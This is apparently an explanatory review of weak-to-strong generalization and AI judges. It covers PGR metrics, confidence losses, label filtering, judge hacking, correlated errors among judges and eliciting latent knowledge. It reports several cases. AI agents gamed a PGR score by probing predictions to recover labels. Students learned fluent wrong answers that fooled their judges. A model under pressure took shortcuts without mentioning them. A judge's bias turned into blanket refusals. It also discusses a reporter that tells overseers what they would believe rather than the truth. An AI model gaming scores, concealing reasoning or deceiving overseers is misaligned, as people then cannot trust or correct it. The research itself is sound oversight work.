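W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 72% and 80%, the PGR is (S − W)/(C − W) = 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

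PGR does not show which errors the student learned. Here are two students that answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, of which their supervisor gets 60 right:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the supervisor is right (out of 60) | 60 | 50 |
| Right where the supervisor is wrong (out of 40) | 12 | 22 |
| Errors shared with the supervisor | 28 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
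| PGR | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A student can also have a high performance gap recovered (PGR) while repeating its supervisor's errors on a small set of inputs. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate and a correctly trained model is 80% accurate. The student matches the correctly trained model except on 2% of inputs, where it copies the supervisor and is always wrong. If the correctly trained model is also 80% accurate on those inputs, the student's overall accuracy is 78.4% and its PGR is still 0.92.

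PGR also credits the labels with what the student could already do before training. In one test in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a weak model answered 43.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly. A stronger model scored 65.1% with no further training, 69.3% after training on the weak model's labels and 73.8% after training on correct ones. Its PGR was 0.85 after training on the weak labels, but would have been 0.72 with no further training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement over the student's score before this training. By that measure, the weak labels produced only 48% of the improvement that correct labels did.

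### OpenAI's experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of each dataset, used it to label the other half, and fine-tuned larger models on those labels.

| Task | What the model had to do | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Language (22 datasets) | Answer two-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
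| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to more than 0.4 when the models were closer in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every case. However, fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some chess students worse at the task than they were before.

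The reward-modelling result matters most for human oversight, because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They could not explain why the results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language tasks.

Some changes helped on particular tasks. The team used a small model to train a slightly larger one, which then labeled data for the next size up. This raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students, but helped little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Training reward models first on the text of the conversations, without preference labels, added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 to their PGR.

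Other researchers have since repeated the setup with open models. *Great Models Think Alike*, for instance, uses it to test whether similarity between supervisor and student predicts how much the student improves.

### Did the students learn the supervisor's errors?

One way to find out is to measure how often student and supervisor give the same answer. They can both be right on at most the share of questions that the supervisor gets right. Any agreement above that share must come from common errors:

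share of common errors ≥ agreement − supervisor's accuracy

Student A agrees with its supervisor on 88 of the 100 questions, so the two must share at least 28 errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task.

Not all shared errors are inherited, because some questions are hard for both models. The strong model in the example gets 20 questions wrong even when trained on correct labels. If all 20 are among student A's 28 errors, student A may have inherited only eight.

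Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it could not have been memorising individual labels. If the label errors had been random, more examples should have helped average them out. The decline therefore suggests that the student was learning systematic errors in the labels.

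Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks, compared with training to the end. But finding that moment requires correct labels. On language tasks, choosing it with the supervisor's labels instead gave a PGR about 0.1 lower, because a student can also score better on those labels by copying the supervisor's errors.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though a larger network has more capacity to represent those errors. This is probably because a short period of fine-tuning gives a model little time to learn errors that don't match anything it already knows. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data the student would copy its supervisor perfectly and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would fall to zero.

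### The confidence loss

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a student for trusting its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Minimising this loss is equivalent to training on a blended label:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

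Suppose the correct answer is yes. The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30%, but the student leans towards yes. With α = 0 the target is 0.3, which pushes the student towards the wrong answer. With α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student becomes more confident in the right answer.

For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Once α is above 0.5, the target is always on the same side of one half as the student's own answer, whatever the supervisor's label. The loss therefore preserves the answers the student gives by that point, including mistakes from its pretraining and any supervisor errors it has already learned.

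On language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made small students slightly worse. The improvement came mainly from students copying fewer of their supervisors' errors. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

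The method also used information that a developer may not have. The team had balanced the datasets so that about half of the answers were yes, and they set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch were yes too. Setting the threshold this way made little difference for most datasets but helped considerably for a few.

### Changing the kind of error

Burns and colleagues also ran tests in which they controlled the supervisor's errors. In one, every model was a linear classifier that answered science questions using features from a pretrained network. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce all of its supervisor's errors, and it improved very little on its supervisor.

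The team then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to keep the accuracy the same. The student became much more accurate than these labels. In a third version, the team randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student came close to the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips but did not exceed it. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory predicts.

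A further test used full fine-tuning on the language tasks. The team started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy, choosing which ones in several ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where a correctly trained strong model was least confident
- on the questions where that model was most confidently right

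PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. Length is easy to detect, so a student can readily copy the errors of a supervisor that fails on long inputs.

In the most extreme test, the team added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's answer, so the student could fit its labels perfectly by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

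### Human errors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warn that this last test could resemble the future problem more closely than their main results do. Their student models were not specifically trained to predict what a small model would say. A future model trained on large amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. If so, it could easily learn to give the answer a human supervisor would give instead of the best answer it knows.

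We can't assume that larger models will keep copying fewer errors. The trend may have appeared because a small model's mistakes are unfamiliar to a large one, and human mistakes may be more familiar. On the other hand, a model trained on human labels would have to predict the human judgment, whereas the model in the test could read the answer in the question. The experiments do not show where human supervision would fall between these two cases.

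Burns and colleagues also point out that their language models had probably seen text about many of the test questions during pretraining. The right answers may therefore have been unusually easy to bring out. To check this, they used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise image models that had learned without any labels:

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Trained on weak labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
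|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller image model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger image model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students were more accurate than AlexNet, so the effect does not depend on having seen labeled answers in pretraining. The larger student was more accurate than the smaller one but had a lower performance gap recovered (PGR), because its potential accuracy was further above AlexNet's.

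None of these tests used a supervisor with harmful aims. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) acknowledges that a misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment to a stronger one, but does not test this for lack of suitable data.

### Filtering the labels

More recent methods come much closer to the results of training on correct labels. In one such method, Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. They then train the strong model only on the labels with the highest trust scores.

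The trust function itself needs trusted labels, but they can come from a related dataset. For multiple-choice questions, the team trained it on one collection of questions and used it to filter labels for five others. The table gives the average results for the pair of models in the earlier PGR example:

| Labels used to train the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.1% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 69.3% |
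| Weak labels with the highest confidence | 69.2% |
| Weak labels on which two weak models agree | 70.9% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 73.7% |
| Correct labels | 73.8% |

Choosing confident labels did not help here, as we would expect if the weak model was often confidently wrong. Choosing labels that two models agreed on helped somewhat, but this keeps any errors they share. Training on trust-filtered labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels for five of the eight students, and better for one.

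With a different weak model, 98% of the labels the filter kept for these questions were correct, though the other 2% could still form a blind spot. The trust function worked less well on a different type of task, such as chess after training on multiple-choice questions. It therefore offers little assurance on a task if nobody can supply trusted labels for similar tasks.

### Errors concentrated in a minority group

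Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors whose errors are concentrated in particular groups. They used image classifiers, not language models. The datasets were Waterbirds, with its misleading backgrounds, and three others with similar misleading cues:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Minority share in original training data |
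|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell water birds from land birds | Background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Classify faces | Link between age and gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Tell cats from dogs | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Recognise nine kinds of object | Background | 0% |

The minority group consists of images where the cue points to the wrong answer, such as a water bird on land. Liu and colleagues paired five pretrained image networks as teachers and students and trained only the final layer of each. They separately varied the minority group's share of the teacher's labeled training data and its share of the unlabeled images that the teacher labeled for the student. They balanced the test images between groups.

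Adding minority images to the student's training data generally increased the student's gain over its teacher when the teacher had been trained on balanced data. When the teacher had been trained on the original, unbalanced data, adding minority images usually reduced the gain, which is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for misleading cues.

The theory in the study explains why. Let a be the minority share in the teacher's training data, b the share in the student's data and t the share in the test. If the teacher and student represent the groups in very different ways and the student has plenty of data, then, leaving out a factor common to both,

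teacher's error = p + M(t − a)²

student's error = 1 + M(b − a)²

Here M measures how different the groups look to the teacher, and p, which is at least 2, is larger when the teacher's features for the groups are more complicated. In a balanced test, t is 0.5:

| Minority share in teacher's data | Minority share in student's data | Teacher's group-related error | Student's group-related error |
|---|---|---|---|
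| 5% | 5% | 0.2025M | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.2025M | 0.2025M |
| 40% | 10% | 0.01M | 0.09M |

The student filters out all of the group-related error in the first row and inherits all of it in the second. In the third row, the student is worse than its teacher overall if M > 12.5(p − 1).

The teacher's group-related errors largely cancel out over the mix of groups it learned from, much as a fitted line is most reliable near the average of its data. A student that cannot represent the teacher's group features learns only the teacher's average behaviour, so the errors also cancel out for the student if its data have the same mix of groups, but not if the mix is different.

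The theory covers only errors that arise because the teacher learned from a limited number of noisy labels. It assumes that the teacher's features are good enough to learn the task perfectly with unlimited data, so it does not cover errors caused by missing features.

Average accuracy can hide errors of this kind. Suppose a student's accuracy falls by 20 points on minority images and doesn't change on other images. Its average accuracy would fall by 10 points on a balanced test, 1 point on a test with the original mix of Waterbirds, and 0.1 points on a test with the original mix of BFFHQ. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using balanced tests and also reporting accuracy on the worst group for the three datasets with clearly defined groups.

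### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues' remedy does not require anyone to know which group an image belongs to. After the usual training, they keep the images on which the student is most confident and train it again on the teacher's labels for those images. The second round uses a gentler loss:

loss = (1 − P^q) / q

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If P is 0.01, ordinary cross-entropy gives a penalty of 4.6, while this loss with q = 0.7 gives 1.4. A student that strongly disagrees with a label therefore faces less pressure to adopt it.

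The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and group mix. On Waterbirds, with a teacher trained on unbalanced data and a student trained on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose by 32% in relative terms, while average accuracy rose by only 7.7%. The new method also did better there than OpenAI's confidence loss.

When the teacher was biased, almost all the images left after filtering came from the majority group, and nearly all of their labels were correct. The method therefore helps partly by removing the minority images that the teacher labels badly. This works if what the student learns from the majority also applies to the minority, as the shape of a bird does. If recognizing the minority cases requires knowledge that the majority images don't provide, filtering would leave the student with almost no examples to learn it from.

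### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described a project in which AI agents searched for better ways to train a model on a weaker model's labels. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supplied the labels, and Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on them. Both are small open models from Alibaba. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

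*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes several of the agents' methods. Many rely heavily on the strong model's existing knowledge. One, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats the strong model's initial prediction as a starting probability, estimates how reliable each weak label is, and combines the two with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the weak label is "no". If the weak model says "no" in 90% of similar cases where the answer is no and in 10% where it is yes, the new probability of yes is

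0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

If those rates are 60% and 40%, the new probability is 0.73, and the strong model's prediction overrides the weak label. The method can therefore correct a systematic error in the weak labels when the strong model's own prediction is right. If both models make the same error, the strong model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

A supervisor this small very probably made systematic errors, but neither account identifies them or reports which ones the student learned. The published scores are averages, which can hide such errors. With the accuracies in the first PGR example, a PGR of 0.97 would leave the student only 0.6 points short of the correctly trained model, and a blind spot covering 0.75% of inputs could account for that whole gap.

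The 0.97 is probably also somewhat flattering. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could choose methods, and even random seeds, that happened to suit the test questions. Results on other tasks are a fairer guide:

| Method | Chat | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Another of the agents' top methods | not given | 0.75 | Made results worse |

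In the new tasks, models judged whether maths answers or code were correct. The second method failed on code because it relied on the strong model's initial judgments, which were much weaker there. Even so, the 0.47 result on coding was about double the human researchers' result.

Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance. According to Wen and colleagues, this was the Bayesian method, which had scored 0.78, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's own summary both call it the best method. Wen and colleagues suspect that it failed because they used a crude way of getting the production model's initial judgments. The result is weak evidence against the agents' other methods, but it shows that a high PGR on two small models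 may not carry over to a large one.

### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without learning from the weak labels:

- In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
- In coding, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and learned which groups were more often right.
- They also ran the code on tests of their own to see whether it worked.
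- They changed one prediction at a time, watched whether the score rose, and so worked out the correct labels for the questions they were least sure of.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and closing one loophole led the agents to find others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks.

Testing on unfamiliar data is a common way to expose shortcuts, but some of these shortcuts also worked on test data from different sources, including harder problems, because the same patterns held there. Choosing the most common answer gives a high average score wherever common answers are usually right. It fails on every problem where the most common answer is wrong, and a student model trained this way would get those problems wrong too.

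## When the judge's errors become the training goal

Anthropic's agents found ways to raise their score without making the trained model better at its task. A language model can do the same when its training reward is another model's approval. The student writes an answer, a judge approves or rejects it, and training makes approved answers more likely. Most students so far in this report learned to imitate their labels instead, and this difference changes which of the judge's errors do the most damage.

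### Copying verdicts and earning approval

Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of the answers it sees. A student trained to predict the judge's verdicts will make roughly the same mistakes at the same rate. If the student is instead trained to write answers that the judge approves, it can succeed by writing correct answers or by writing incorrect ones that the judge accepts.

For example, on ordinary questions, the judge might approve 65% of the student's attempts, with 60% being right and 5% wrong. Then 5 in 65 approved answers, or 7.7%, are wrong. On questions the student can't solve, the judge approves only the 5% of attempts that it misjudges, so every approved answer is wrong.

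Now suppose a fifth of the questions are of the second kind, and a developer lets the student retry each question and keeps the first answer that passes:

| Attempts allowed per question | Unsolvable questions that get an approved answer | Wrong answers in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 34% | 14.9% |
| 32 | 81% | 23.2% |
| Until one passes | 100% | 26.2% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. Retrying just gives the student more chances to find an answer on which the judge errs.

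Reinforcement learning goes further than this filter because it makes the student's later attempts resemble the ones that passed. If seven of eight attempts at a question fail and the eighth passes with a wrong answer, training pushes the student towards that answer, and the 5% can then grow.

Numerical scores have the same problem. Suppose the judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error, and that quality and error vary independently, each following a normal distribution with an average of zero and the same spread. A student that copies the scores is trained on errors in both directions. But if a developer picks an answer that scores 2 points above average, we should expect only 1 of those points to reflect quality and the other to be error in the answer's favour. If the judge occasionally makes very large errors while quality varies little, the highest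 scores will come almost entirely from error.

### Approval without accuracy

Researchers first studied this problem in reward models. Gao and colleagues reported in 2022 that training against a reward model can first improve a student's real performance and then harm it, a pattern called overoptimization. A 2024 study by Wen and others, separate from the Anthropic project, found that RLHF also taught models to mislead their human evaluators, as Zhou notes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026).

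With AI judges, the initial improvement may never come. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for the smaller student on 200 new problems, before and after 150 training steps:

| Judge (parameters) | Answers the judge approved | Answers that were correct |
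|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 combinations of student and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of relying on the judges, the larger student gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not progressed. The smaller student did not clearly improve even with correct rewards, so the judges explain its losses but not its lack of improvement.

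Most of the wrong answers that passed were fluent solutions with a slip in them. The 7-billion-parameter judge approved one that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations). Even so, the best judge approved about a fifth of wrong answers before training and about half by the end. Size alone was a poor predictor, since judges of 7–8 billion parameters from different developers varied widely.

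Zhou had one model, Qwen3-4B, write answers to maths problems, judge them, and train to prefer the ones it had approved. Its accuracy was low because the answer format kept it from reasoning at length. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training on correct answers instead left the approval rate almost unchanged and raised accuracy by 3 points.

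The damage depends on how often the student is wrong. If a share a of its answers is correct, and the judge approves a share F of the wrong answers and rejects a share M of the correct ones, then

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − a)F − aM

This gap can never exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the gap after training was only 9 points. That fits the worked example, in which most of the harm came from questions the student couldn't solve. A judge may therefore seem safe on tasks the student has mastered but fail on harder ones.

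Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can also hide a problem without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that applied such pressure. Talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Which errors spread to new questions

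Some errors that a judge rewards don't affect the student's answers to other questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance trained two models of 7–8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An approved answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned nothing, and abstaining earned half a point.

Wrongly approved answers mostly affected only the questions they were given to. On training questions, judges approved their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. This makes sense for isolated facts, since learning the wrong author for one book doesn't help with the next. Preferences about the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. In all eight runs that tested this, students rewarded for long answers also gave long answers to new questions.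 The maths students probably did worse because they could reuse the form of a convincing but wrong solution on other problems.

When the judge's wrong rejections fell on one kind of question, the student began refusing other questions of that kind. In one experiment with 750 training questions, the student, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered 12 questions about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the student replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had previously answered correctly, including that of the Roman Empire. It could still name most of them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused.

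The judge also rated these answers as likely to be correct. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic. But the researchers had set a strict threshold that required more than 98%, because a student trained with a lenient judge never learns to abstain.

The reward explains how a mild bias in the judge became a rule in the student. Abstaining earns half a point, so answering earns more on average only if the judge approves more than half of such answers. At the strict threshold, four judges approved 13–45% of correct answers about former states and 54–92% of those about present-day ones. A student that copied these verdicts would answer some questions of each kind. But if it maximises its reward instead, and can tell the two kinds apart but not which individual answers will pass, it should refuse every question about former states and answer every one about present-day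 states. The Llama students came close to this, refusing to give 89–98% of the former-state capitals they had known and 1–6% of the present-day ones.

The researchers checked that so few verdicts could have this effect by setting the 12 by hand and leaving everything else unchanged. The student refused 31% of the former-state capitals in the test when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were rejected.

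The problem did not show up in ordinary test scores. The judges' students refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, close to the 26.6 for students trained on equally strict but random rejections, but the refusals were concentrated in different kinds of question. Yue and Vance recommend taking answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting, before training, how many the judge rejects for each kind of question.

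### Judges that resemble the student

A judge is especially likely to approve a wrong answer when the judge would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested the effects of similarity between judge and judged models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance:

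similarity = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. C is what A would be if the models had the same accuracy but made their errors independently. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, are always certain of their answers, and make independent errors, they will both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement, C, is 0.653. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.57.

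Goel and colleagues gave 39 models roughly 8,700 difficult exam questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

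One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%. On the multiple-choice versions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Marks can therefore still be unfair when the judge is not the model under test.

Similarity also matters when the student imitates labels. The team trained strong models on weak models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The less similar the two models were on a task, the more the student improved (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 with the initial gap in accuracy held constant). These were the average accuracies:

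| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also used all of the supervisor's knowledge | 89.2% |

The supervisor started out more accurate than its student because it had already trained on the tasks, so each model had knowledge that the other lacked. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the correctly trained strong model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which suggests that it was using its own knowledge. On questions that the supervisor got right and the correctly trained model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge gained from the supervisor. Some of this could be chance, since two training runs of the same model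 also differ on some questions. The last row of the table implies that PGR, which treats training on correct labels as the ceiling, may understate how much a student can improve.

These results are correlations. To establish causation, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge or supervisor without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

### Errors that become more alike

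More capable judges make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to catch by comparing models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each was to models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

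*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, in two sets of models, one of 349 and one of 71. The larger set probably overlaps with the one Goel and colleagues used, so the smaller set is the better replication. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

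Mistakes in the benchmarks could account for part of the trend. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions and every good model answers those questions correctly. They would make up 7.5% of the apparent errors for a model that scores 60%, but 30% for a model that scores 90%. Better models would then seem to share more errors even if they had no more in common.

Bad answer keys can't explain shared errors in forecasting, because actual events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1–0.3. Surprising events, which mislead every forecaster, account for some of the correlation in both groups.

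### When a panel of judges helps

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. How well this works depends on the average correlation r between the judges' errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

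Other panels have similar limits. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.5 independent votes, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping data, and its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

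The SynthAVE panel still outperformed every one of its members, but Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best judge on any of three datasets, and did worse on two of them, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Simple arithmetic shows that both results are possible. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% by majority vote if their errors are independent, and stay at 80% if they always err together. But if one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, the vote reaches only 86.8% even with independent errors, because the weaker judges outvote the best one too often.

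Panels therefore help most when their members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right less often than the best model (84.3% compared with 90.5%), although the models were answering questions instead of judging answers. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

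But choosing the best judge requires trusted labels. A developer without them may still prefer a panel, because it usually does better than a judge picked at random. Kohli points out that an earlier study favouring panels compared them with the average judge, not the best one.

Training a student against a panel of judges tests the panel more severely than grading a fixed set of answers does, because the student can search for answers that every judge gets wrong. In the example at the start of this section, the student got an approved answer to 34% of unsolvable questions within eight attempts. Suppose a second judge must also approve each answer. If it also passes 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent of the first judge's, the 34% falls to 2%. If it passes 60% of the wrong answers that the first judge approved, the 34% falls only to 22%. With unlimited attempts, even an independent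 second judge would not help on these questions, because both judges would eventually approve the same wrong answer.

Panels of judges did not solve the problem. Zhou showed the wrong answers from the maths experiment to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had to approve unanimously. The panel passed 44% of the student's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, although the student had trained only on its own approval. Yue and Vance used a panel as the reward. A majority vote of its five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states, and the two students went on to refuse 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. As the earlier proof showed, comparing the judges would not have revealed an error they all shared.

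Changing how a single judge worked made far more difference in Zhou's maths test. The judge still approved 72% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to solve the problem again and compare answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Such a judge approves a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so the method will offer less protection if the errors of students and judges keep becoming more alike.

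## Getting correct answers when the overseer cannot check them

An overseer (the person or weaker model whose judgments train a stronger model) is harder to fool after working out the answer independently, but only on problems the overseer can solve. On harder problems, the overseer may approve wrong answers and have no way of noticing. The stronger model may still contain the information that the overseer lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report such information when nobody can check the report.

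### Two ways to answer the same questions

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. Its main network, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plans they rate highly. A plan can earn a high rating by protecting the diamond or by letting a thief take it while the camera shows a fake.

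To tell these plans apart, the developers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter can use the predictor's internal calculations, and the developers train it on answers from people who have seen the footage and the actions. Training could produce a direct translator, which finds the part of the predictor's calculations that tracks the diamond and puts it into words. It could instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what it calculates a person who saw the footage would believe.

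The argument that training may produce the human simulator goes as follows:

1. To predict faked footage accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The information needed for a true answer is therefore available.
2. The training answers record what people believe after seeing the footage and the actions.
3. Where people are right, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score.
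4. Where people are wrong, the human simulator matches the training answers and the direct translator does not.
5. The training answers therefore never favour the direct translator, and any systematic error in them favours the human simulator.
6. In use, the system searches for plans that get good reports. If the reporter is a human simulator, plans that fool people pass.

In the notation used earlier, the direct translator outputs f(x) and the human simulator outputs f(x) + e(x). With squared loss, the translator's average loss is higher than the simulator's by the average of e(x)². If the overseer makes no errors on the training questions, the two have the same average loss, and something other than the labels determines which one the model learns.

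The first step is plausible for current models. For instance, the trust functions described earlier could often predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. The fifth step follows from the third and fourth. Most of the disagreement is about what breaks the tie.

### Is the truth simpler to learn?

An optimistic reply is that the direct translator is simpler. A human simulator has to model how people reason about everything they see, while a translator only has to locate a few concepts that the predictor already represents. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and developers can strengthen this effect by penalising complexity.

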